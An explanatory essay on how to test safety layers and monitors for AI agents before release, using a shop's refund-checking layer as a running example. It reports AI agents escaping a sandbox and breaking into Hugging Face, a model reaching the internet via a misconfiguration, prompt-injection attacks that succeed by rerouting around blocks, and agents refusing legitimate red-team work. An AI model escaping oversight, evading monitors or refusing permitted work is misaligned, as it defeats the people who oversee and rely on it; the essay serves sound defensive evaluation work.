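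Wu then set rules for analysing the enforcing period, including which days would count, and promised to publish a negative result. Wu planned for 14 days, but a rule excluded the first because the software did not yet record which mode it was in, and the last was lost because the computer was off. The observer gave no verdicts during the remaining 12 days.

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are correct. With no flags, the calculation is zero divided by zero, so Wu reports precision as undefined. Wu could easily have announced 12 days without a false alarm as perfect precision, and a promise made in advance about how to report the result is a good defence against that. The 12 days support only the claim that switching the observer on did no visible damage. By October 5, another 56 daily records had accumulated, also without a verdict.

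The paper's abstract and introduction say the analysis rules were set before the enforcing period began, but the passage that lists the rules dates them to July 31, several days after that period began, and says only that Wu had not yet read the data. The observer was also producing daily reports throughout, and a person read at least some of them during the shadow period. The shop could avoid doubts about when its own criteria were set by giving a dated copy to somebody outside the project before the first shadow verdict.

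### What the quiet days hid

Before switching modes, Wu checked the mode setting and found that it had no effect. The program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the setting. This had gone unnoticed because shadow mode was the default. Anyone who changed the setting to "on" would have left the observer in shadow mode without knowing.

After that repair, enforcement began but had no effect for a day, because the software added the observer's verdicts to its list of problems after preparing the material for scoring. Reports wrongly stated that the verdicts affected the scores. An audit of the code found the mistake on the first day of enforcement. The results would not have exposed it, because the observer gave no verdicts, so a working connection would have produced the same scores as a broken one.

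A status display can catch some faults of this kind. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) shows the saved version of a policy separately from the version in force, so administrators can see whether a change has taken effect. This would help detect a switch that isn't connected, but detecting a verdict that arrives too late to matter requires a deliberate test with an action the layer should stop.

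These were two of ten faults that Wu records in the observer itself. The other eight were:

| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| For five days it scanned three disabled jobs, while its log reported success | One of its reports mentioned an old warning, and a person traced the cause |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a sound text and reported that the text was cut off | A person checked the original |
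| Preview runs changed the production record | Code audit |
| Its own tests added invented failures to the production record for about two months | A check of the data before the switch |
| It could display the language model's confidence that a text was sound as confidence that it was false | Code audit |
| It would have recorded success even if it had failed to write its report | Code audit |
| It twice accused a working duplicate filter of failing | A person questioned its daily report |
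| Its list of error labels was out of date, so it could have recorded a day of total failure as free of serious problems | Code audit |

The observer caught none of these on its own during ordinary operation. Wu's first draft listed only eight faults, and a comparison with the project's change log revealed the other two.

Some of the faults weaken the shadow results. The false alarms about the duplicate filter were discovered on July 6 and 9, midway through the 26 quiet days. The period still counts as quiet, apparently because the count covered only the five text checks. In late September, Wu found an eleventh fault: when a source produced several sections in one day, the observer read only the last. In both modes, it had therefore skipped some of the text on which its quiet record is based.

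The observer also passed a nightly report that contained two false credibility labels. A person noticed them in August, after the study had closed, and Wu added a sixth check for them the same day.

### Would a dead component pass?

A component that did nothing would have met Wu's three criteria, because it would raise no false alarms, have a quiet shadow period, and cost nothing to run. The offline tests would catch a checker with broken rules, but not a sound checker that was reading the wrong files, as the observer did for its first five days. Wu accepts that the live results don't show whether the observer had nothing to catch or was unable to catch anything.

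Wu replies that the decision is easy to reverse. Changing one setting returns the observer to shadow mode, so a mistaken release should do little harm. The argument is reasonable for this observer because the worst likely result of a false alarm is a lower score and an unnecessary alert, and a person still decides what to do.

Even there, the reply has two weaknesses. Rollback depends on the mode switch, which turned out not to be connected. People also need a reason to roll back, and a checker that never fires doesn't give them one. Meanwhile, they may stop looking for failures themselves. Wu already credits the observer with taking over the human search for known kinds of failure, although the weekly human review continues.

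Rollback is less useful for a layer that blocks actions, because returning the shop's layer to shadow mode would stop further false blocks but wouldn't bring back a customer who had left over a refused refund. The shop can also expect more evidence than Wu had. Over 26 days its agent would propose 52,000 actions, and on the earlier assumptions the layer would flag about 725. If it flagged none, something would probably be broken. A layer that guards only a rare action, such as deleting customer records, might flag nothing in that time even if it worked, so the shop would have to test it with its own trial deletions.

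There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's figures. It covers one system, which Wu owns, and Wu also labelled the incidents and would have judged any live verdicts. Anthropic's Claude helped to build the observer, write up the incidents and draft the paper. Wu discloses this and acknowledges the danger of having "the same pair building, judging, and reporting on the observer". The code and records are public, so others can rerun the offline tests. But there are only 14 test cases, so the true error rates could be far from those observed. Earlier repairs may also have made the system's falsehoods rarer before the observer started checking for them.

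The faults are stronger evidence than the scores, because one case is enough to prove that a layer can have a clean shadow record even when its decisions aren't connected to anything that can block an action. The shop can check for this in an afternoon by sending its layer a forbidden refund on a test account and seeing whether the refund goes through.

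## How many observations are enough?

A single blocked refund on a test account proves that the layer is connected, but it is almost no evidence of how often the layer would miss a harmful action. A longer record with no misses is better evidence, and we can calculate how much better.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a layer misses each harmful action with the same unknown probability u, and that each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n harmful cases without a miss is (1 − u)^n. If u were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a clean run would be a surprise, and testers conventionally rule such a rate out. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

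(1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound. With more than about 30 cases, it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same formula gives an upper bound on the false-block rate if n is the number of acceptable actions.

| Clean results | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 100 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 of 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
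| 432 of 432 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

AANA's minimum of 100 records, if all were clean, would therefore be compatible with an error rate as high as 3%. Nearly all of those records would be acceptable actions, so they would limit the false-block rate but provide little evidence about the miss rate. Soni's system blocked all 432 attacks, which gives an upper bound of 0.7% on its miss rate for attacks of the kind in that collection. Wu's observer caught all six known failures, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 39% even for the kinds of failure it was built to detect.

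The 95% means that testers who use this method many times will get a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular layer's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

When there are some failures, the result is an interval with two ends. Anthropic's test of the action checker in Claude Code found 9 misses in 52 cases, or 17%. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate r for which the observed 17% is within 1.96 standard errors:

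|9/52 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/52).

The miss rates that pass range from about 9% (one harmful action in eleven) to 30% (nearly one in three). Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 1,400 cases.

### Thirty days at the shop

The shop's earlier figures were based on a rate of one harmful action in 200. If the rate were one in 10,000, thirty days would still give 60,000 actions, but only about 6 of them would be harmful.

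If the layer flags all 6, its miss rate could still be as high as 39%. If it flags 5, the interval for its miss rate runs from 3% to 56%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 harmful cases without a miss. At 6 a month, the shop would need about 50 months to collect them, without changing the layer in that time.

The same month provides more than enough data to estimate the false-block rate. If the layer flags 240 of the 59,994 acceptable actions, the rate is 0.4%, with an interval from about 0.35% to 0.45%. A shadow period can therefore measure precisely how often the layer would annoy customers while showing almost nothing about how much protection it would provide.

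A zero-failure test can also reject good layers. A layer with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. The shop could decide in advance to allow one miss, but it would then need 473 cases for the same assurance, and the good layer's chance of passing would rise only to about 32%.

### Five right and 240 wrong

A layer with a 0.4% false-block rate and a 17% miss rate sounds accurate. Over the thirty days it would flag about 240 acceptable actions and 5 harmful ones, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. In the symbols of the earlier cost formula, where p is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of correct flags is

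p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

At the old base rate of one in 200, the same layer's flags would be correct about half the time.

Enforcement would then block 48 acceptable actions for every harmful one, so by the cost formula it is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least 48 times as bad as a false block. At this base rate, half the flags would be correct only if the false-block rate fell to about 0.008%, or 5 false blocks a month.

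Sending the flagged actions to a person instead would give staff about eight referrals a day, with a real one every six days. Reviewers start approving mechanically under these conditions. *VeriWeave Govern* recommends recording the number of unnecessary reviews, how long cases wait and each reviewer's load, which would at least let the shop see the problem developing.

### Misses outside the review queue

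Measuring the miss rate requires reviewing actions that the layer allowed, because every miss is among them. Reviewing only the flagged actions is less work, since there are 245 of them against 59,755 allowed, but it shows only what share of the flags were correct. Reviewers would see the same 5 correct flags whether the layer had caught 5 of 6 harmful actions or 5 of 500.

Road tests of self-driving cars have a similar gap. California requires companies to report each time a test car's software gives up control or its human driver takes over. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) warn that these records probably understate the failures of individual sensors. An undetected failure that did not cause a crash may never be recorded.

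Sampling the allowed actions fixes the bias, but at this base rate it takes many hours of review. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen actions a day, at a minute each, spends 50 hours a month and covers 5% of the allowed actions. If there is one miss a month, that reviewer would find one about every 20 months, compared with every ten days under the earlier assumptions. Even if the reviewer finds nothing in a month, there could be nearly 60 misses among the unread actions. With 5 catches, that would be a miss rate above 90%. To rule out as few as 6 hidden misses, staff would have to read about 23,500 actions, which would take about 390 hours.

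The shop can learn more from the same hours of review by reading a larger share of the actions that are more likely to cause harm. It might read half of all large refunds but only 1% of order lookups. Each miss found among the large refunds then counts as two, and each miss among the lookups counts as 100, to account for the actions nobody read. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every action has some chance of being selected, but a single unexpected miss among the lookups would change it a lot.

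### When the arithmetic misleads

All these figures rest on assumptions that can easily be false for a safety layer, and the errors usually make the layer look better than it is.

The cases may not be independent. If the shop writes 30 fraud scenarios and makes ten versions of each by changing names and amounts, it has 300 cases. But if the versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, they amount to only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound after a clean run is 9.5% instead of 1%. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example from software that tracks people in video. One of the better systems failed to detect about 24% of the objects across all frames, and it lost 22% of the tracked objects for most of the time. If the failures had been scattered at random, almost every object would have been detected in most frames. They suspect that an object missed once tends to be missed repeatedly,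 and a refund scam that gets past the layer once would probably get past it again.

Results from one kind of work may not carry over to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran an agent based on a small model through AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. Without any safety layer, none of 560 attacks succeeded in the office-workspace tasks, which would give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the success rate. In the Slack tasks, 25 of 105 attacks succeeded, or about 24%, which is more than 40 times the bound from the workspace tasks.

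Conditions also have to stay the same, and enforcement changes them. In the same experiments, blocking an action sometimes led the agent to take a different path, and an attack that had failed without the layer then succeeded. With the stronger judge, this happened in only five pairs of runs, far fewer than the number of attacks it prevented. With a weak judge, the layer caused about as many successful attacks as it prevented. Changing the agent's model, its tools or the layer also changes the conditions, so the count of observations has to restart.

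The calculation does not hold against an adversary. A miss rate of 1% is an average over some set of attempts, but a thief can try a hundred variations, find one that works and keep using it, which makes the miss rate for that thief 100%. The shop can write its own attacks to test the layer, which is the only practical way to collect 299 harmful cases quickly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building checkers for untrusted software. Its developers first wanted AI attackers to invent their own deceptions, but the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop, so the developers used a fixed list of planted defects instead. The paper acknowledges that the list covers only attacks somebody could name. Running it again after repairs confirms that the repairs stop those attacks, but not that they would stop the next variation.

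Repeated testing can let an inadequate layer pass even when nobody cheats. If the shop restarts its count after every miss, a layer that misses 1% of harmful actions will eventually produce 299 clean cases in a row, after about 1,900 cases on average. If the shop tests 20 inadequate layers, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Wu fixed the criteria before reading the data, which guards against this if the criteria also include when to stop testing.

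Tuning on the results has the same effect. *Persona Guardrail* uses its shadow period to find legitimate requests that its rules don't cover and adds them to the list of allowed ones. This is sensible, but the false-block rate on the same traffic will then look lower than the rate on next month's traffic. Choosing the blocking rule after the test can also change which guard looks better. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compared two trained guards. One let fewer attacks through when only the most serious rating led to a block, but the other did slightly better when lower ratings also led to a block. The paper reports both rules and does not use the test results to choose between them.

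### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what testing could contribute to such a claim. They considered the best possible news, a test of some length t₀ with no failures at all, and an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate. The probability of surviving a further time t is then

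t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the software will last another 1,000. Likewise, an observer must see a billion failure-free hours before there is a 50% chance of a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as software improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures in a command-and-control system during testing. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. The faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and each matter less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time.

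In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long this would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. A good estimate would require more than one failure.

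Littlewood and Strigini also examined having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote, a popular way around the problem. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That figure depends on independence, and when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. The shop would face the same problem if it bought a second safety layer. Two layers that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss about 3% if their misses were unrelated, and 17% if they missed the same ones.

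A refund checker is a much easier case than an aircraft. It doesn't have to fail less than once in a billion hours, and it can judge stored cases far faster than new ones arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach the airliner standard in a little over a year. But somebody must also determine whether each answer was right, they add, which can take far longer than running the test. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and said the doubt was now whether the test set-up and its answer key could be trusted. For the shop, realistic harmful cases and reliable labels are scarce.

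Standards bodies have not settled how many observations are enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for its most demanding safety level, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Others have treated the 1993 results as fixed numerical limits on the reliability anyone can claim. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading in their 2011 article because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect.

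### Letting earlier evidence count

The zero-failure bound ignores any earlier evidence about a layer. A Bayesian analysis starts from a stated degree of belief and updates it with the test results, so good earlier evidence can shorten the test. But nobody can justify a precise belief about every possible miss rate. Bloomfield and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, which only requires the assessor to state how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

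Suppose the shop wants to be 95% sure that the miss rate is no more than 1%, and starts out 90% confident that it is no more than 0.1%. In the least favourable case, all of that 90% sits at exactly 0.1%, and the other 10% sits just above 1%, where the layer is inadequate but hard to catch. After n harmful cases without a miss, the shop's confidence is

0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

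This passes 95% at 83 cases. The answer changes a great deal with the starting confidence:

| Confidence beforehand that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Clean harmful cases needed | Time at 6 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 14 months |
| 50% | 326 | 54 months |
| 10% | 569 | 95 months |

Compared with the 299 cases the ordinary bound requires, a well-supported starting belief shortens the shop's wait by three years, and a sceptical one lengthens it by almost four. The method doesn't determine which row applies to the shop. A vendor's record could support the top row if its last ten layers had all met the 0.1% target and the new layer were similar to them. For an observer with no other information, a formula from Littlewood and Strigini would then put the expected chance that the new layer also meets the target at 11/12, or 92%. But showing that any one of the earlier layers met the target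 would have taken about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the tests must use the same version of the software throughout, which is awkward for anything that changes often.

Bayesian methods can also update the estimate after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) updates confidence in a traffic-cone detector as results arrive from simulated driving. Its standard starting point is equivalent to two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. From there, six catches out of six give an expected miss rate of 12.5%. Starting with twenty imaginary observations, half of them failures, would give 38% from the same results. The method also departs from strict Bayesian updating by cutting confidence as soon as performance falls below a set threshold, which is reasonable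 for a safety component. It still assumes that successive periods of observation are independent.

### Starting from tolerable harm

The 1% limit in these examples is a round number with no particular basis in the shop's business. The airliner requirement, by contrast, can be traced to a judgement about harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, they do not consider the requirement unreasonable.

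The shop can reason in the same direction. If it expects N harmful attempts a year at an average cost of h each, and can tolerate losses of T a year, the highest acceptable miss rate is

T / (N × h).

If one in 10,000 of the agent's proposed actions is harmful, it proposes about 73 harmful actions a year. Suppose 70 are fraudulent refunds averaging $80 and 3 are wrongful deletions of customer records. If the owner accepts $1,500 a year in refund fraud, the layer can miss up to 27% of the fraudulent refunds. Catching 10 fraudulent refunds without a miss would support the claim that the layer stays within that limit, and the shop could collect those 10 cases in two months.

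The number of attempts is uncertain too. A count of 6 harmful actions in a month is consistent with a long-run average of about 2 to 13. A careful owner would use the upper figure, which lowers the acceptable miss rate to about 12% and raises the requirement to 23 clean cases. Collecting them would take about four months at the observed rate, still far less than 50 months.

False blocks need their own limit, because the easiest way to reduce misses is to block more. When *AgentPolicyForge* applied its stricter rule to an untuned guard, the share of attack episodes that succeeded fell from about 20% to 3%, but the share of harmless episodes wrongly blocked rose from under 4% to nearly 15%. If the shop's staff can correct 60 wrongly refused requests a month, the limit is 0.1% of acceptable actions. A layer that wrongly blocks 0.4% of them fails, however few frauds it misses.

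The result for deletions is very different. If the owner will accept one wrongful deletion in 20 years, with 3 attempts a year, the layer may miss at most 1.7% of them. Supporting that target takes 179 harmful cases without a miss, which would take about 60 years to arrive naturally. When the evidence cannot support the target, Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article allows for a less demanding one, as long as people openly treat the change as a decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence. Their 1993 paper describes another approach, from British nuclear regulation. Under its guidelines, a safety case could not assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and any further reliability had to come from separate protection. The shop's equivalent is a person who approves each deletion, which may take a few minutes a week if deletions are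 rare.

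## What other evidence should a gate require?

The error rates calculated so far cover only actions that a working layer has judged. They leave out refunds that bypass the layer and reach the payment provider, periods when the layer is down, and referrals that nobody reads. A release gate should require evidence on each of these from a separate test.

| Claim | Test | What counts as failure | Who should run it |
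|---|---|---|---|
| The layer detects known and new harmful actions | Replay past incidents, then try new attacks | It misses a past incident, or more new attacks than its limit allows | Developers replay the incidents; somebody who hasn't seen the rules writes the attacks |
| No action reaches a tool without passing the layer | Call each tool directly, and compare the payment provider's records with the layer's | One action runs without a valid verdict | A security tester who didn't connect the layer |
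| It behaves as intended during faults and overload | Crash it, slow it down, give it outdated data and exceed peak traffic | It lets through an action it should hold, or holds one it should let through | Operations staff |
| People can handle the cases it refers | Send staff a busy day's referrals with known frauds hidden among them | Cases wait too long, or staff approve too many frauds | The customer-service manager, with somebody else hiding the frauds |
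| Its records can be trusted | Alter and delete records, and make the log fail | Nobody notices, or the log differs from what happened | An auditor who has no part in running the log |
| Rollback works | Return the layer to shadow mode during a normal shift | It takes too long, or verdicts still have effect | The staff who would be on duty |

Many of these are seeded-fault tests, in which someone breaks something on purpose to see whether the intended check catches it. Examples include crashing the layer, deleting a record, and hiding a fraud among the referrals. A shop that waits for real faults may learn as little as Wu did from 26 quiet days.

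### From detection to rollback

OpenAI has evidence of how its monitoring handles both known and new incidents. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company later replayed the recorded activity with expanded monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That is a good result, but recorded agents can't change tactics when somebody responds. In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged this new case within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

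Even that would be too slow for the shop. Its agent pays a refund within seconds, so the shop's test has to count a late verdict as a miss. The test should also mix the attacks with harmless requests that resemble them, since a layer that blocks everything would pass a test made only of attacks.

Whether an action can bypass the layer depends on where the check is. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software environment for agents that can acquire new tools as they work. The environment puts each check at the operation that touches a file or an outside service, because a check inside the agent's usual tool doesn't cover other ways of reaching that file or service. If the shop's agent can run its own code, and that code can read the payment provider's password, the agent can pay a refund without using the refund tool.

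Zhang reports no unauthorized effects and no false denials, each out of 119, but warns that a denial is evidence only about the action denied. The shop therefore needs to compare the provider's list of refunds with the layer's list of verdicts. The provider's list covers every route, so a refund without a matching verdict must have bypassed the layer. Zhang also discloses an exception, a read-only check of a code repository that runs before the normal authorization. A gate could accept an exception like that if somebody has written it down and it can't change anything.

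Fault tests need to measure how long a stop takes. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes OpenAI's central system for halting its research models. The software that runs a model must get permission from this system before producing each answer. If the system fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule first to its frontier research. A deliberate stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software reuses stored permissions. On average, the shop's agent proposes less than one action in 35 seconds, but an agent stuck in a loop, making two calls a second, could make 70 calls in that time.

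A crash can also leave the outcome of an action unknown. A tester can cut the power after the payment provider has received the $80 kettle refund but before the shop's software has recorded the result. Software that assumed the payment had failed could send the refund again, for a total of $160. Zhang's system marks the outcome as unknown and does not blindly resend the request. It can request a receipt if the provider supports it.

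The number of cases an agent will need to refer to people is hard to predict from its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. It looked for the rule that sent the fewest cases to a person while meeting a reliability target, choosing each rule on one set of cases and testing it unchanged on others. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At 2,000 actions a day, that difference would mean 192 more reviews a day for GPT-5.4.

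The method takes a model of the human reviewers as an input, so the shop would still have to test its actual reviewers. A simple test is to hide known frauds among the referrals. If staff approve 4 of 10 hidden frauds, human review stops only about 60% of the fraud that the layer refers, however quickly staff clear the queue.

Soni's software protects its records with a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Each record's hash also depends on the record before it, so altering one record breaks the chain, and Soni's test located the altered record exactly. Somebody who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the hashes, so the shop should keep a signed copy of the latest hash elsewhere. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to the database could alter the records in *Agent libOS*. Hashes also can't show that a record was true when the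 software wrote it. Wu's observer could have recorded success after failing to write its report, and the chain would still have been intact.

A gate should require the people on duty to rehearse a rollback, because the developer who knows how to do it may be asleep when the shop needs it. They should return the layer to shadow mode and propose a forbidden refund on a test account. The refund should go through, and the log should record that the layer would have blocked it. They should also check what happens to cases that are waiting for a person when the mode changes.

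### Gates written before the code

In a July 2026 study of Antahkarana, a software environment in which AI agents learn and act, Soni turns several of these claims into automatic tests. Besides writing acceptance tests before each feature, Soni rechecks a set of invariants, properties that must hold in every version, at each release. The central invariant is that no action reaches a tool unless the system has just approved that action and issued a matching single-use token.

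To check this, Soni built a small model of the approval process, with the verdicts, the tokens, the part that carries out actions, and a supervisor that can halt an agent. A state is one complete combination of these, such as an approved action with an unused token and an agent that is still running. A program checked all 291 reachable states and found none in which an action ran without a valid token, a token worked twice, or an agent acted after the step in which the supervisor halted it.

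A faulty checker that always reported success would have given the same result. Soni therefore made broken models on purpose and required the checker to reject them. One model let actions bypass approval, and the checker found a violation in four steps. It found a reused token in five steps and an action by a halted agent in eight. The checker's tests fail if it accepts any of these models. The shop could copy this by keeping a test version of its system in which the refund tool accepts requests without a verdict. Before each release, staff would confirm that the bypass test reports a failure on this version.

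The check of 291 states is a proof about the model, within the small limits that Soni set. The model leaves out the component that scores how risky an action is, so the proof shows that every action needs approval but not that the approvals are right. Soni reports that with default thresholds, the system missed 50%, 58% and 67% of the cases it should have caught in three test collections. After tuning, it missed none, although the proof about tokens would have held with either setting. The system raised no false alarms before or after tuning.

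Soni also tests whether the model matches the real software by replaying records of the software's behaviour through the model, and the release fails if the model rejects a record. The study reports a million records without a rejection, but these were synthetic and all showed legal behaviour, so they are evidence only that the model accepts legal behaviour. The only evidence that it rejects illegal behaviour comes from one hand-made record of a bypass.

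The 432 blocked attacks mentioned earlier are evidence about the running system. They come from a set of 500 cases, and each tried to make a language model carry out planted instructions. Soni doesn't report what happened to the other 68 cases, so the result doesn't show how often the system stopped legitimate work.

Soni then added features over six more releases, and the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, all of which passed at the latest release. This is useful evidence that the new features didn't break anything the tests cover. It isn't 4.6 times as much evidence of safety, because the number of tests depends on which features Soni added and how finely Soni divided the checks. The claim that a machine checked all six original action-safety invariants at every release is also not fully supported, because the detailed results for the 291 states cover only three of them and there are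 only three broken models.

Soni designed the software, wrote and ran the gates, and reported the results, which Soni calls "self-graded". A developer who writes the test first can still choose an easy target. Soni planned a public challenge for outside attackers, but it was not complete when the study appeared.

### What AANA requires

AANA's production requirements are a checklist for the organization that will use the layer. Meeting them often shows less than their titles suggest.

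| Requirement | What meeting it shows | What would test safety |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 days of shadow mode and 100 records | The layer observed proposed actions over two weeks | Checking the verdicts, with enough harmful actions among them |
| 14 named metrics, including misses and false blocks | The monitoring policy lists them | Measured values within stated limits |
| Audit records kept for 365 days in storage that prevents changes | A retention policy exists | Trying to delete a record |
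| Human review of high-impact, uncertain and irreversible decisions | The rules send such decisions to people | Timing real reviewers and hiding frauds among their cases |
| An incident response plan | Somebody has written one | Rehearsing it |
| Sign-off from the business owner, security and governance | Named people have accepted responsibility | Showing them the failures and letting any of them refuse |

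Only two items, the shadow period and a separate requirement for measured pilot results, clearly require somebody to run the layer. The shop would collect 100 records in about 72 minutes. If one action in 200 is harmful, there is a 61% chance that none of those records would involve one. The two-week minimum is more useful because it would cover about 28,000 of the shop's actions and include every day of the week. AANA specifically rejects a single burst of test records.

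AANA requires operators to track the miss rate, which it calls the false-accept rate, but sets no maximum. A layer that missed 90% of harmful actions could meet this requirement as long as the metric appeared in the policy. Operators also can't calculate the miss rate from the required log alone. To protect privacy, the log must leave out the original prompts, the agent's proposals and the evidence behind each verdict. Nobody could tell from it whether the kettle refund was for the right customer. The shop would have to judge each sampled action from the order records and add only the result to the log.

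This is also why AANA's certification command leaves the final decision to people. The command reads files, so it can check that a log covers 14 days and that an approval is on file, but not whether the order database is up to date, whether reviewers answer at weekends, or whether the owner understood the risks before signing. It even relies on a label in the operator's own file to distinguish a blank template from evidence from a real deployment.

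Leaving certification to people is sensible because it stops an operator from presenting a program's output as a safety certificate, but it doesn't ensure that the people who sign check more than the program did. In a small shop, one person may also hold all three roles, so the three signatures represent only one person's opinion. The documents still have some value because they record commitments that an auditor can test. For example, an auditor can test a commitment that nobody should be able to delete a record only if the shop has made one.

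A gate also needs a rule for combining results. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, by a researcher at an evaluation vendor, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour, its instructions and working information, its compliance, and its governance. It combines the four scores with a geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20 have an ordinary average of 76 but a geometric mean of 64. The geometric mean could still hide a serious defect, so a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence prevents approval whatever the overall score. At the shop, one confirmed bypass should block release, while slow reviews might only limit how many actions the layer may refer.

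### Joining the evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states its assumptions. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why those systems are safe enough. That proposal does not cover businesses like the shop, which build on other companies' models, but the method works for them too.

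The shop's main claim might be that refund fraud will cost no more than $1,500 a year. The earlier calculation set the limit on the miss rate at about 12%, but it assumed that every refund reached a working layer. Write b for the share of harmful refunds that bypass the layer and d for the share of the rest that arrive while it is down and failing open. With a miss rate of m, the share that the layer stops is

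(1 − b)(1 − d)(1 − m).

If b is 2%, d is 1% and m is 10%, 12.7% of harmful refunds get through. Someone who read only the detection report would approve the release because the layer met its own limit, even though the system as a whole did not meet its limit.

The formula also assumes that harmful refunds are no more likely than others to arrive during an outage, and the case should state this assumption. A thief who can overload the layer can choose when it goes down, so for that thief d could be close to 100%. If the shop holds all refunds during an outage, d is zero, and the fault test can confirm that the refunds are held.

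Writing out the argument can also reveal mismatched evidence. If the attack test used June's version of the layer and the bypass test used July's, the shop has no complete case for either version. Similarly, a miss rate measured on refunds under $50 doesn't fully support a claim that covers refunds up to $200.

### Waymo's approvals and OpenAI's proposal

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software for its driverless taxis. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. Some of the criteria measure driving, such as how the software's predicted collision rate compares with a benchmark for human drivers. Others measure whether engineers have finished necessary work, such as analysing hazards and resolving serious bugs. One covers improper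 stops and cars that get stuck, so an overcautious car can also do badly. A safety layer with many false blocks should likewise do badly at its release gate.

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before each evaluation, but the paper doesn't give the numbers, so readers can't tell how strict the targets are. Waymo often uses a new criterion only for information at first, then adds it to the formal review later if it proves suitable. It therefore tests some of its safety criteria in a kind of shadow mode before they affect a release.

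The expert responsible for each method proposes targets and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation to a Safety Board, which approves both the targets and the release. The board can also set conditions, such as a maximum mileage, a slower rollout or a narrower range of weather. It weighs the twelve criteria together and gives none automatic priority, although single events have blocked releases. A separate internal team writes the safety case, so that the people who run the methods don't argue for their own work, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

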